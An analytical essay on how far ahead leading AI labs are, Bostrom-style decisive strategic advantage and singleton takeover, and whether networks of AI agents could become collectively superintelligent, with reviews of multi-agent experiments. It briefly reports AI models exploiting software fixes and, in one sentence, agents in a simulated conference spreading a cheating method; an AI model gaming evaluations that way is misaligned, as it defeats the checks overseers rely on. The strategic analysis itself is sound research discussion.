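Falling prices spread each ability widely but don't necessarily shrink the lead. In the $r = 2$ model, a follower still reaches every level three months after the leader, even when it is 169 times less efficient. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. A model half a year behind can evidently still be dangerous. By the same reasoning, a second superintelligence might follow the first within months if the first project did nothing to prevent it.

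### Models that outsiders can't use

All these measurements compare released models. If one lab releases its models a month after finishing them and another waits four months, they will look three months apart even if they are equally advanced. The leader could also be much further ahead than its released models show.

Some of the strongest abilities now reach the public late or not at all. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most powerful hacking abilities only to trusted testers at first. Anthropic's engineers used both Claude models before their release, including for software migrations that it says would otherwise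 have been infeasible. Rival labs get the same head start with every model they build.

### The cryptography discoveries

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave outsiders a rare look at what they had in private. They announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they had been there for anyone to find. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The companies say the discovery is not an immediate threat to the public.

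Cryptographers try hard to break each other's systems, so this was a difficult target, and two labs succeeded within months of each other. That suggests their best private models were at a similar level. If neither lab got the idea from the other, secrecy would not have kept this progress to one company. But the companies haven't named the algorithms, so they may have found different weaknesses. They are also withholding the exact dates. Discoveries made "in recent months" could be a week or three months apart, and that difference would be important under accelerating growth.

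If more results become too dangerous to publish, rivals will learn less from each other's papers. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail how Mythos Preview helped find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. In December, by contrast, the two companies published no methods, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. But they also pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs", and they are moving their own systems to safer cryptography by mid-2027 because they expect others to find such weaknesses.

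### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that the first project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. He compared the length of the lead with the length of the transition to superintelligence. In past races for important technologies, such as nuclear weapons and rockets, one country was often years ahead of the next. If the transition takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second one starts. It could then stop its rivals and become what Bostrom calls a singleton, the world's single top-level decision-maker. If the transition takes decades, many projects will go through it together. Bostrom thought a transition of at most a few years was more likely than a slow one, and he expected a single winner unless there was extensive collaboration.

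Leads in AI are much shorter than the four years between the first American and Soviet nuclear tests, so the transition would also have to be much shorter for one project to finish before a rival starts. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and $r = 2$, the whole transition lasts about 3.4 months, and a project with a three-month lead would be nearly finished when its rival began. With $r = 1$, a thousandfold gain takes ten months, so the two projects would overlap for seven months, with the leader 8 times ahead. Most central estimates of $r$ lie between about 0.8 and 1.9, so Bostrom's single winner is possible but far from certain.

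Hanson objects that feedback loops also work outside the leading project. If better software makes it easier to write better software everywhere, the leader gains little on the rest of the world. He adds that a project that isolates itself to protect its methods gives up the revenue it needs to grow. His point about feedback loops is right if rivals have similar methods and computing power, as the top labs seem to have now. His point about revenue looks weaker, since Anthropic earns a lot without revealing its methods.

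A large technical advantage also doesn't automatically give anyone control. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not take over the world. Bostrom considered this case and replied that internal disagreements and uncertainty about the outcome might hold back a superintelligence less than they would a government. Even if so, an AI project would need to turn better software into power over the people who own factories, armies and most of the world's chips before those people reacted. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses well before they told the public. A government that learned of a much larger advantage would probably want to control it, which might make one country dominant instead of one company.

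A single project could build a superintelligence without a decisive strategic advantage. For example, two labs could each build one independently in the same month. The length of the lead mainly affects whether the first superintelligence would have equals and how much time everyone else would have to respond.

### Why today's small leads settle little

The leads measured so far come from a period when people did most of the research and a few months made little difference. A seven-week lead is an efficiency advantage of about 20% if efficiency doubles every 6 months, but a factor of about 130 if it doubles every week. Rivals kept up in 2025 and 2026, but that doesn't show they could keep up with a lab whose research was accelerating. Several ways of copying also take weeks or months, including hiring someone and training a large model on another model's answers.

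The opposite inference is just as unreliable. Nobody knows whether growth will accelerate that much, and a lab whose AI has just begun to speed up its research may have a rival that reached that point a month earlier.

Epoch AI's index offers one way to tell whether the leader is pulling away. Each equal step on the index seems to correspond to multiplying efficiency by roughly the same factor, so under steady growth a follower with a constant delay should stay a constant number of points behind. If the gap in points kept widening while the delay in months stayed the same, the leader would be pulling away. Between October 2025 and May 2026, the gap between open and closed models widened from about 7 points to 8, but the delay also grew by a month, and both changes are too small to mean much. A lab that started to pull away might keep its best models to itself, in which case the index would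 show the change late or not at all.

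## How many AI systems together could become superintelligent

A lead over rival labs would matter less if superintelligence arose outside all of them, in a network of AI systems that no single company had planned. *The Coming Technological Singularity*, by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), lists four ways technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence. One is that large computer networks, together with the people using them, might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.

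Vinge suggested treating the worldwide Internet as a combined human and machine tool, and thought this might lead to superhuman intelligence before anything else did. His evidence was Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. He believed computer systems had become so complex that administrators could keep them running only with the help of Usenet's "group mind". Usenet is a good example of people solving problems together, but Vinge didn't explain how a network that helps its users would become more intelligent than they are.

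He also asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would add up to any human insight if a dog's mind ran very fast. He was writing about speed, but the same doubt applies to numbers, since a million dogs would presumably do no better. Anyone who expects superintelligence from a collective therefore has to explain what its members could do together that none of them could do alone.

### Drexler's services

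Drexler explained this as a division of labour. In his model, each AI system provides a service, meaning it performs a bounded task for a client and then stops. A translation system, for example, may need superhuman knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but it uses that knowledge only to translate.

In the workshop slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) uses a series of questions and answers to argue that AI systems come from research and development, which is a collection of tasks, and that AI will be able to automate these along with other human tasks. He concludes that AI will do more and more of the work of improving AI, and that people will end up with services for practically every task. "Comprehensive" in the framework's name corresponds to "general" in AGI.

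The most important service is developing new services. Suppose an insurer wants to detect forged invoices and no existing system can do it. One AI system works out what the insurer wants and asks about anything unclear. Others propose designs, train a detector and test it. After release, another system monitors the detector's mistakes and arranges upgrades. The detector never learns to do anything else, but the services together now cover one more task. Drexler argues that this gives people everything they would want from a general-purpose AI that rewrites itself, so they would have little reason to build one.

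Recursive self-improvement can happen in this model without any system improving itself. Some services find better algorithms and training methods, which other services then use to build new systems.

Drexler's model is much less specific about who would own the services or how many separate AI systems there would be. He deliberately describes what AI does without specifying how developers build it, so one large language model could provide thousands of the services he describes. He also points out that a company with many self-driving cars can learn from millions of miles of driving a day, and that pooling experience like this can give "decisive advantages to centralized development". A few very large companies could therefore end up providing the AI services.

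### How a patchwork would work

Tomašev and colleagues describe a network that would be harder for one company to control. Their example is a financial report that no single agent in the network can write. Agent A, the orchestrator, receives the request and has to find agents with the skills it lacks. It asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. If the agents have different owners, Agent A may have to pay for their help.

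A patchwork AGI would be able to do the same for nearly all cognitive tasks. When no agent had the right skill, the network could split the task into smaller parts, reframe it, or have several agents work on it together.

An orchestrator that only forwards requests won't notice that Agent C has confused millions with billions, or that Agent D's trend comes from a change in accounting rules. An orchestrator that can catch such mistakes in every field already has much of the general ability that the network was supposed to supply. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork might also form without a central orchestrator, if agents can find each other and borrow or buy skills directly. The members would then have to catch each other's mistakes.

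Tomašev and colleagues expect such a network mostly for economic reasons. The best general model is too expensive for the vast majority of tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough. Even if the best models become much cheaper, a specialised one may still cost slightly less. This demand creates many specialised agents, along with software that sends each task to a suitable one. AGI would then be a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents in which people mostly give directions and check results. The researchers expect this economy to discover and meet people's needs far more efficiently than any centralised model could, because knowledge of those needs is spread across the economy.

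This account is convincing for routine work, since a company that sorts a million emails a day has no reason to pay for a model that can prove theorems. It is less convincing for superintelligence, which has to do the hardest work that exists. Someone trying to design a new drug or a better AI will often pay for the best model available, because the result is worth far more than the computing bill.

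### What would let a patchwork form

Agents from different developers can work together only if they can communicate. Tomašev and colleagues think shared protocols may matter as much as the agents' skills. They mention Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which give AI systems standard ways to connect to tools and to each other.

The network also needs low transaction costs, which are the costs of finding an agent, connecting it, agreeing on terms and checking its work. Suppose splitting a job among five agents saves $10 before transaction costs. The split loses $5 if each agent adds $3 of these costs, but saves $9.50 if each adds 10 cents. Lower transaction costs could therefore make many new collaborations worthwhile at about the same time.

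Past technologies suggest that this may take a while. When companies adopted electricity and information technology, they first had to reorganise, and measured productivity could fall before it rose. But Tomašev and colleagues also consider a case of "hyper-adoption", in which standards remove nearly all the friction and the network becomes complex faster than anyone can build safeguards for it. The change could also be sudden if separate agents already have all the necessary skills and a better orchestrator is the first to combine them.

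People might not notice, because a patchwork has no release date. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a patchwork AGI exists when a network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. To see it coming, observers could track:

- the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can complete
- how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability
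- whether some agents form stable, closely connected clusters, which might act as "intelligence cores"

These measurements would be hard to make. To show that no member could do a task alone, a tester would have to try every member, and developers might update many of them before the test was finished. Records of which agents exchange messages belong to many companies, which may not want to share them.

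It is also unclear how much human help a patchwork AGI could have and still count as one. People with AI tools can already do everything that people can do, so the idea would be trivial if every such group counted. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a network as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it hired people only for narrow or physical jobs while the agents set the goals and coordinated the work.

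### Thinking as a conversation

A patchwork of AI systems could have very broad abilities without being cleverer than its best member at anything. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue that groups also think better than individuals. They note that primate intelligence scaled with the size of social groups, not with the difficulty of the habitat. They also give the example of a Sumerian scribe who helped run a grain accounting system without understanding what it did for the economy. They consider the system functionally more intelligent than the scribe.

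Their newest evidence comes from inside individual AI models. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B are reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Evans and colleagues report that this text often resembles a discussion among people with different points of view, who question, check and reconcile each other's claims. When the researchers encouraged this kind of conversation, the results indicated that it caused part of the models' advantage on hard problems. Nobody had trained the models to reason this way, and in related experiments, rewarding models only for correct answers made their reasoning more conversational.

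This is evidence that internal debate improves reasoning, but it does little to show that superintelligence would not come from a single project, because the whole debate took place inside one model. Evans and colleagues also imagine future agents that would copy themselves, give each copy part of a problem and then combine the results, but one company could run all of the copies.

They also point to Moltbook, a social network where AI agents interact, as an early glimpse of larger AI societies. Moltbook shows that many agents can exchange messages, but not whether doing so makes them more capable.

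### Why different systems might beat copies

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), University of Pennsylvania philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo give a better reason to want separate systems. They expect deep scientific breakthroughs to come from groups of AI agents that think differently. They don't think it's enough for a model to criticise its own work, because a gap in its training data, such as missing information about some chemical interaction, would also affect its criticism.

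One argument for diversity is that a diverse group tries more approaches, and one member can often continue where another gets stuck. For example, Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data revealed constraints on the structure of DNA, and James Watson and Francis Crick, who had different theoretical tools, used those constraints to build a full model.

A diverse group is also slower to settle on a wrong answer. For decades, most researchers believed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, partly because an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters kept pursuing the bacterial hypothesis, which turned out to be correct.

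Finally, a group can be both cautious and bold, because its members can take different approaches. In the late nineteenth century, the evidence suggested that powered flight was impossible or extremely distant. Most researchers could reasonably believe this while the Wright brothers tried to build an airplane anyway.

A calculation shows why shared blind spots matter. Suppose each AI system answers 70% of a set of hard yes-or-no questions correctly, and a group of them gives the answer most members choose.

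| Members of the group | One system | 11 systems | Thousands of systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies that always agree | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Systems that all get the same fifth of the questions wrong, but otherwise err independently | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Systems that always err independently | 70% | 92% | nearly 100% |

In the middle row, the group reaches its limit with 11 members. Adding thousands more doesn't help, because they all get the same questions wrong.

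The historical cases are less decisive than the calculation. Human science needed groups partly because one person can learn only a few fields and lives for a few decades. Nobody could compare the scientific community with a single mind that had read every paper and could work for a thousand years. Singer and Garzino Demo also picked cases in which a minority was right. Most unpopular hypotheses are wrong, and a group must spend resources to keep investigating all of them.

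Singer and Garzino Demo describe several ways developers could make AI systems differ. The easiest is to add randomness, so that copies of one model try different words and ideas. Developers can also give copies different perspectives, for instance by asking one to reason as an economist and another as a political theorist. The deepest differences come from training models on different data or building them with different architectures, which makes them less likely to fail on the same questions. Singer and Garzino Demo don't count "mixture of experts" models, which send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of a network, because developers train all the parts together towards the same goal.

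The AI systems could all belong to one company, which could build several different models and organise them as Singer and Garzino Demo suggest, with AI research groups, independent reviewers and even artificial granting agencies.

### Specialisation that pays for more specialisation

Genewein and colleagues describe how a group of AI systems could keep improving through what they call cooperative self-improvement. Agents that specialise can do the same work with fewer resources. The group uses the freed resources to run more agents, and a larger group has room for narrower specialties, which free more resources. As a human example, they say Albert Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for food, even with every earlier physics text available.

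If a group on a fixed budget simply adds agents, it eventually spends too much of its effort on communication. Cooperative self-improvement avoids this only if specialisation keeps saving more effort than the extra coordination requires.

The result therefore depends on how quickly the savings shrink. If each round of specialisation cuts the resources needed for a given amount of work by 20%, then after ten rounds the group can do about nine times as much with the same resources. If the savings are 20% in the first round and halve in each later one, it can never do even 1.6 times as much.

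People have a strong reason to specialise, because learning medicine takes years and learning law takes more, but one AI model can know both. Genewein and colleagues write that specialisation in today's AI groups is "often superficial", since the members are usually general models with different instructions. These groups gain mainly by working in parallel. Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether cooperative self-improvement will ever be a major source of AI progress.

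### If individual systems hit a ceiling

A collective would matter most if individual AI systems stopped improving near human level. They might stop because of the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis from Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the Google DeepMind report. AI models learn mainly from human writing, so they inherit concepts such as force and causality that people took thousands of years to develop. They might be very good at recombining these concepts but unable to form new ones from raw observations.

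Genewein and colleagues illustrate this by imagining a modern AI trained on the same amount of text, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a system could reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the concept of universal gravitation. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, has proposed a similar test, in which an AI would have to discover general relativity from what Einstein knew in the early 1900s. He said in 2025 that AI could not yet do this.

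Even with such a ceiling, someone could keep adding systems. Genewein and colleagues cite a rough estimate that the number of AI workers could grow 25-fold a year. At that rate, a lab with 1,000 human-level systems would have 625,000 after two years and over 15 million after three. They suggest that scale alone might make such a group superhuman.

That seems plausible for problems that mostly need a lot of skilled work. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of proving a theorem and a computer can check the proofs. If the attempts are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 500 copies succeeds. But if the theorem needs a concept that no copy can form, each copy's chance is zero and so is the group's, which is the same problem as with Vinge's dogs. The imagined human experts that a superintelligence has to beat can form new concepts, so a collective without that ability would lose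 to them on some problems.

The barrier may not exist. Lerchner's case for it is a philosophical argument that computation needs an experiencing agent to connect symbols to the physical world. Genewein and colleagues treat the barrier's existence as an open question, and suggest that AI might form new concepts by interacting with the world and learning from raw sensor data. Testing those concepts would take physical experiments, which more computing power can speed up only to a point. A collective of AI systems would also have to wait for these experiments, but it could run many at once if it had enough laboratories.

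### One owner with millions of copies

The best-known description of a collective with one owner is Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeats an earlier definition of "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The computers used to train it could run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. The copies could do unrelated tasks or work together, and the company could train some of them further as specialists.

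Such a country could be a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, and one project would own it.

Whether separately owned agents would do better is partly a question about firms. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because buying every piece of work on the market costs money. Buyers have to find sellers, learn prices and negotiate contracts, while a manager can tell an employee what to do. But managing people also costs money, so a company grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as buying it outside.

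AI could make it cheaper to arrange work both with outside suppliers and inside a company. Suppose arranging a piece of data analysis costs $5 with an outside supplier and $4 internally. Shared protocols might cut the outside cost to 50 cents, while using a copy of the company's own model might cut the internal cost to 10 cents. The company would still do the work itself, because arranging it internally is still cheaper. So even if low transaction costs produce a dense network of agents, as Tomašev and colleagues expect, the network may not have many owners.

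Companies might grow larger than they do today. Big organisations are slow partly because information must pass through many layers of management. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could talk to every employee. Copies of one model can also share memories, and what one copy learns can directly update the others. A company could train one copy to be an excellent tax lawyer, run ten thousand duplicates of it for a week before the filing deadline, and then switch them off.

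The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic argument for markets in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, and no central planner has all of it. In Hayek's example, if a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without needing to know about the mine.

Planners fail partly because they can't receive enough information or process it quickly enough, a problem that AI greatly reduces. They also fail because some knowledge never reaches them. A mechanic may recognise a failing machine by its sound without being able to describe what sounds different, and a bank won't give an AI company its customers' records just because they would be useful. AI doesn't remove these obstacles, although sensors and contracts can reduce them.

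Hayek's argument is good evidence that the participants in an economy together know more than any one company does. However, he argued against planning a whole economy, and a project can operate inside a market. If tin becomes scarce, for example, Anthropic's suppliers see the higher price like everyone else. Companies with over 100,000 employees already plan their internal work centrally. To reach superintelligence, a project would have to outperform a group of experts no larger than one of these companies.

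A project could also run an internal market, giving its agents budgets and letting them bid for chips, so that computing power went to the experiments the agents considered most valuable. This market would have a single owner, who could change the rules or shut it down.

### Cheap communication or independent errors

The main weakness of a country of identical geniuses is that they may all be wrong about the same things. Fast communication could make this worse. Singer and Garzino Demo cite research showing that closely connected groups with similar methods tend to amplify their early results and settle on them too soon. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which a method of cheating spread quickly from one agent to the others. A project might therefore do better research if it kept some of its teams from reading each other's work until they had finished.

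Separation doesn't remove blind spots that come from training. The project could train several different models to remove them, but they would have to share its training budget. With ten models, each would get a tenth of the computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so each model would be roughly a year behind what the project could have built with the whole budget. An option that takes less computing power is to train one main model and a few smaller ones, with different data or architectures, to find its mistakes. However, a small model may miss errors in work it can't follow.

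The project could also pay for access to other companies' models and use them as critics. It would then benefit from the ecosystem's diversity, but only if rivals were willing to sell access. It would also have to show those rivals some of its work, or at least its questions, which might reveal what it was trying to do.

Having many owners doesn't guarantee diversity either. The leading labs train similar kinds of networks on much of the same text, so their models may share many blind spots. Ten companies with nearly the same model might produce less variety than one company that deliberately built three different ones. But a market protects unpopular ideas better than a single project does. If one company's managers reject an approach, another company can still try it, whereas a single project that rejects the right approach may not find out that it was right.

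### Whether one general model would absorb the specialists

The most serious objection to the patchwork account is that general models may learn to do whatever the specialists can do. In the financial-report example, the agents differ mainly in their tools. One can search, one can read filings and one can run code. A general model with all three tools could write the report by itself. Developers can also train a general model on a specialist's answers or have it practise similar tasks.

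Specialised AI systems may not keep their advantages for long. Ordinary models from the big labs trail specialised forecasting systems by only about six months. As part of their evidence that AI abilities are uneven, Tomašev and colleagues note that most models could complete software tasks of less than three hours. Individual models still have gaps, but Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by spring 2026.

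Drexler objected to the idea of one system that can do everything, arguing that a general ability to learn lets a system acquire any skill, but each skill still takes time, information and computing power. This is true, and labs do spend heavily on training tasks for particular fields. But a lab pays for that training once and can then run as many copies of the model as its chips allow, so one general model can work in far more fields than one human learner.

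A more lasting advantage of specialized models is that they cost less to run. Sorting emails doesn't require a general model's knowledge of law or chemistry, so small models will probably keep doing such work. But an AGI project could make its own small specialists by training them to imitate its general model.

Greater intelligence also doesn't give a model access to an organisation's data or permission to act for it. A bank's agent can see the bank's accounts because the bank allows it to, and a hospital's agent may have permission to order tests. If superintelligence needed thousands of such permissions, a project would have to negotiate for them, and the organisations that granted them could later withdraw them. But much of the work of improving AI takes place on a lab's own computers, with its own code and data, and needs no outside permission.

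Collectives would still be needed if general models absorbed specialists' abilities. A single running copy can process only a limited amount of material at once and do a limited amount of work per hour, so a company with a large problem would still divide it among many copies. But absorption would make a patchwork of different companies' agents less likely to become superintelligent first. If general models catch up with the best specialists within about six months, a patchwork could have general ability for only about that long before a single model had it too.

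## What experiments with groups of AI agents have found

When a group of AI agents solves a hard problem, its best member might have solved the problem alone. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, therefore count a group as collectively intelligent only if it beats its best member:

$$g(f_1, \dots, f_n, \mathcal{I}) > \max_i f_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $f_i(x)$ is the result agent $i$ gets alone, and $g$ is the result all $n$ agents get together. $\mathcal{I}$ stands for how they interact, for example which agents can read each other's messages. If five agents would score 40, 50, 50, 60 and 70 points alone, the group has to beat the best score of 70, not just the average of 54.

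The formula leaves out computing power. Four agents that each think as long as one agent use four times as much of it, and one agent with four times as long to think might do just as well. A fair test therefore gives both sides the same total computing power. A project faces the same constraint, because it has a limited number of chips to use on one long line of thought or on many shorter ones.

Comparisons at an equal budget don't account for speed. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models direct teams of agents, measures speed separately by comparing the time the agents' work took in parallel with the time it would have taken in sequence. A team that only matches its best member's performance but finishes ten times faster could still matter a lot, because the threshold for superintelligence proposed by Genewein and colleagues includes finishing in a fraction of the time.

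### Two million agents on Moltbook

Li and colleagues ran their test on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with over two million members in April 2026. The agents run on OpenClaw, software that gives a language model a memory and keeps it browsing, posting and replying in a continuous loop. They have no assigned roles and don't have to read what other agents write.

The researchers added their own agents, which looked like ordinary members. These agents posted three kinds of tasks and did not steer the discussion that followed. The hardest tasks were questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark that even the best models mostly failed at the time. The second kind was school arithmetic with the facts spread over several comments. In one example, an agent asked how many points a basketball player scored in four years, and other agents mentioned that she played 40 games a year and averaged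 21 points per game. The easiest task was to continue a count by posting the next number.

| Task | Posts | Posts with replies from ordinary agents | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exam questions | 2,158 | 35 | A correct answer appeared under 4 posts |
| Arithmetic with scattered facts | 103 | 10 | 11 of 17 replies were correct |
| Counting | 50 | 15 | 6 of 17 replies were correct |

On the exam questions, GPT-5.2 alone got 7% right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 15.7%. Moltbook's two million agents got 0.2%.

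Nearly all of that gap comes from questions that received no comments. On the 35 that did, Moltbook got four right, which is hard to distinguish from GPT-5.2's five in one comparison and three in another. But discussion didn't help. A judge model that read each thread as a whole found that only three reached the right answer, although four contained a comment that gave it. About three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant.

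Li and colleagues also checked whether the comments contained useful hints. They removed the direct answers and showed the rest to nine models. With these hints, three models did better on the 35 questions, five did worse and one did the same. No score changed by more than four questions.

This is strong evidence against the idea that agents become collectively intelligent just because there are many of them on one network. Evans and colleagues had called Moltbook an "embryonic" glimpse of future AI societies, and it was evidently still at a very early stage in 2026. The test is much weaker evidence about agents that have a reason to cooperate. Moltbook's agents gained nothing by answering an exam question, whereas agents in the patchwork that Tomašev and colleagues describe could earn money for their help. The two sides also used unequal amounts of computing power, because the Moltbook agents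 used almost none on the 98% of questions they ignored.

### Teams and single agents on the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google, ran a much more controlled comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They let single agents reason for more rounds to match a team's total budget.

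The teams differed in how they communicated. In some, the agents worked separately and a final step simply put their answers together, without comparing them or taking a vote. Others had a coordinator that divided the work and checked the results. In a third type, the agents debated as equals. The average success rates, in percent, were:

| Task | One agent | Team without communication | Team with a coordinator | Team that debates |
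| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Finding information on the web | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| Office work with many tools | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| Fixing software bugs | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |

On the sixth kind of task, working on a computer's command line, adding a coordinator lowered the success rate from 34% to 28%. Working in a team made almost no difference on average across all the tasks and team structures.

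The average combines very different results for tasks that agents can do in parallel and tasks that have to be done in order. In financial analysis, one agent can read the news while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations. None of them needs the others' results until the end. A single agent with the same budget had to do this work one step at a time and examined too little.

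Crafting an item in Minecraft takes only a few steps, each depending on the one before. A single agent could look up the recipe, move the materials into place and craft the item in three turns. A coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used up its budget on reports about the task.

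Kim and colleagues also concluded that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Their data fit this only roughly. For instance, debating teams did slightly better than a single agent at office work, even though the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. The study also covered only six kinds of tasks, and tasks such as Minecraft and finance differ in many other ways, so it is hard to separate out the effect of a high single-agent success rate. If the rule holds, better models will make teams less useful for any given task, but they will also make harder tasks feasible, and teams could help with those.

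### What gets lost in messages

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared one agent with five kinds of teams on questions that require several facts in sequence, such as where the composer of a film's music was born. They gave both sides the same number of thinking tokens, the small pieces of text in which a model reasons before it answers.

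The single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which is too little for useful reasoning. With 500 tokens, it answered 39% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 38% for teams that debated and 37.6% for teams that passed the work along a chain. These differences are small, so the teams' main disadvantage was that they added complexity without improving the answers.

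Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem from information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything that a single agent can see, and $M$ the messages that a team writes based on $C$. Then

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. An agent with the full text could always write the summary itself and reason from that, so in principle it never does worse than an agent that sees only the summary.

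The theorem assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of all the information it has. Real models overlook things in long texts, so one that reads a good two-page summary may do better than one that reads the 500-page original. The theorem also assumes that one agent can see all the information, which isn't true if a bank and a hospital each hold part of it. And it covers only the information in the messages, not the work needed to find the answer. A chess position contains all the information needed to determine the best move, but finding that move can still take a very long search, which many agents could share.

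In *Position*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) also argue from theory but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that a system that sends each task to a specialist can learn from far fewer examples than one general model, because each specialist has a simpler problem. But they assume that the system always picks the right specialist and that the general model learns nothing about how tasks divide into simpler kinds. Current general models are good at a wide range of tasks, so they have presumably learned a lot about those divisions. Tran and Kiela's experiments are better evidence about today's systems, though only for one kind of question.

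### Communication gets expensive

Messages also take time and computing power. If every agent in a team of $N$ agents sends one message to every other agent, the team sends $N(N-1)$ messages. That is 12 messages for four agents, 240 for 16 agents, and almost a trillion for a million agents.

Agents in larger teams also have to cope with more possible situations. *s³* (2026) trained teams of four to cooperate and tested them with up to 16 members. According to the paper, an agent that waits for reports from all its teammates can be in 8 situations in a team of four, depending on who has reported so far, and 32,768 in a team of 16. The agents can't learn what to do in each situation separately, so they have to learn a general rule, such as waiting until everyone has reported.

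Kim and colleagues counted the turns, or rounds of reasoning and response, that agents needed per task. A single agent needed about 7, a team with a coordinator 28, and a team with both a coordinator and direct messages between members 44. They estimate that doubling a team's size roughly triples the number of turns, so on a fixed budget, each agent has less capacity left for the problem as the team grows. In their tests with up to nine agents, teams built on the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven members. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding agents to a coordinated team improved results little once it had five.

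Like employees of a company with 100,000 people, AI agents can report to coordinators or post their results in one place instead of each writing to all the others. If 48 agents each post once on a shared board, they produce 48 posts instead of 2,256 separate messages, and each agent can read only what it needs.

### When agents build on each other's work

In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave up to 48 copies of Claude Opus 5.5 a shared message board but no coordinator. The agents searched for theoretical materials in which an exotic state of electrons has a larger energy gap, which would help the state survive at higher temperatures. An exact simulation checked each candidate.

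The best groups increased the gap 10.8-fold from the first starting point and 16.3-fold from the second. Six agents that worked alone from the first starting point increased it 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold. Of the six that worked alone from the second, three found nothing that passed the checks, and the best increased the gap 11.5-fold.

Each member of a group used fewer tokens and simulations than an agent working alone, but 18 agents that each used half as much as a single agent would still use nine times as much in total. A fair comparison would give one agent the whole group's budget, or run 18 separate agents and take the best result.

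Still, how the group found its solution suggests that it did more than make extra attempts. In a group of 18, one agent found a 1.3-fold improvement by changing the strength of certain patterns in the electrons' wave function. A second agent raised this to 2.4 by also changing their phase, or timing. A third combined useful patterns that six agents had found, reached 2.9, and then improved the result in steps to 10.6. Large gains required changing strength and phase together. The group did this in 45% of its requests to the simulation, but the agents working alone did it in less than 1%, so additional agents working alone would probably have made the same mistake.

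In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) spent the same amount of money on one agent, on four agents working separately, and on a team of four agents that could see each other's solutions and scores. The tasks were scored automatically and included a programming contest problem and training a small language model. The team had the best average on all four tasks, beating the separate agents by 10% on average and the single agent by 22%.

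However, the team also had the advantage of restarts. Three times during each run, the researchers deleted the team's history except for its best solution and let the agents start again from there, because agents become cautious as their history grows. On the programming contest problem, the team's typical changes shrank from about 150 lines of code to 30 before the first restart.

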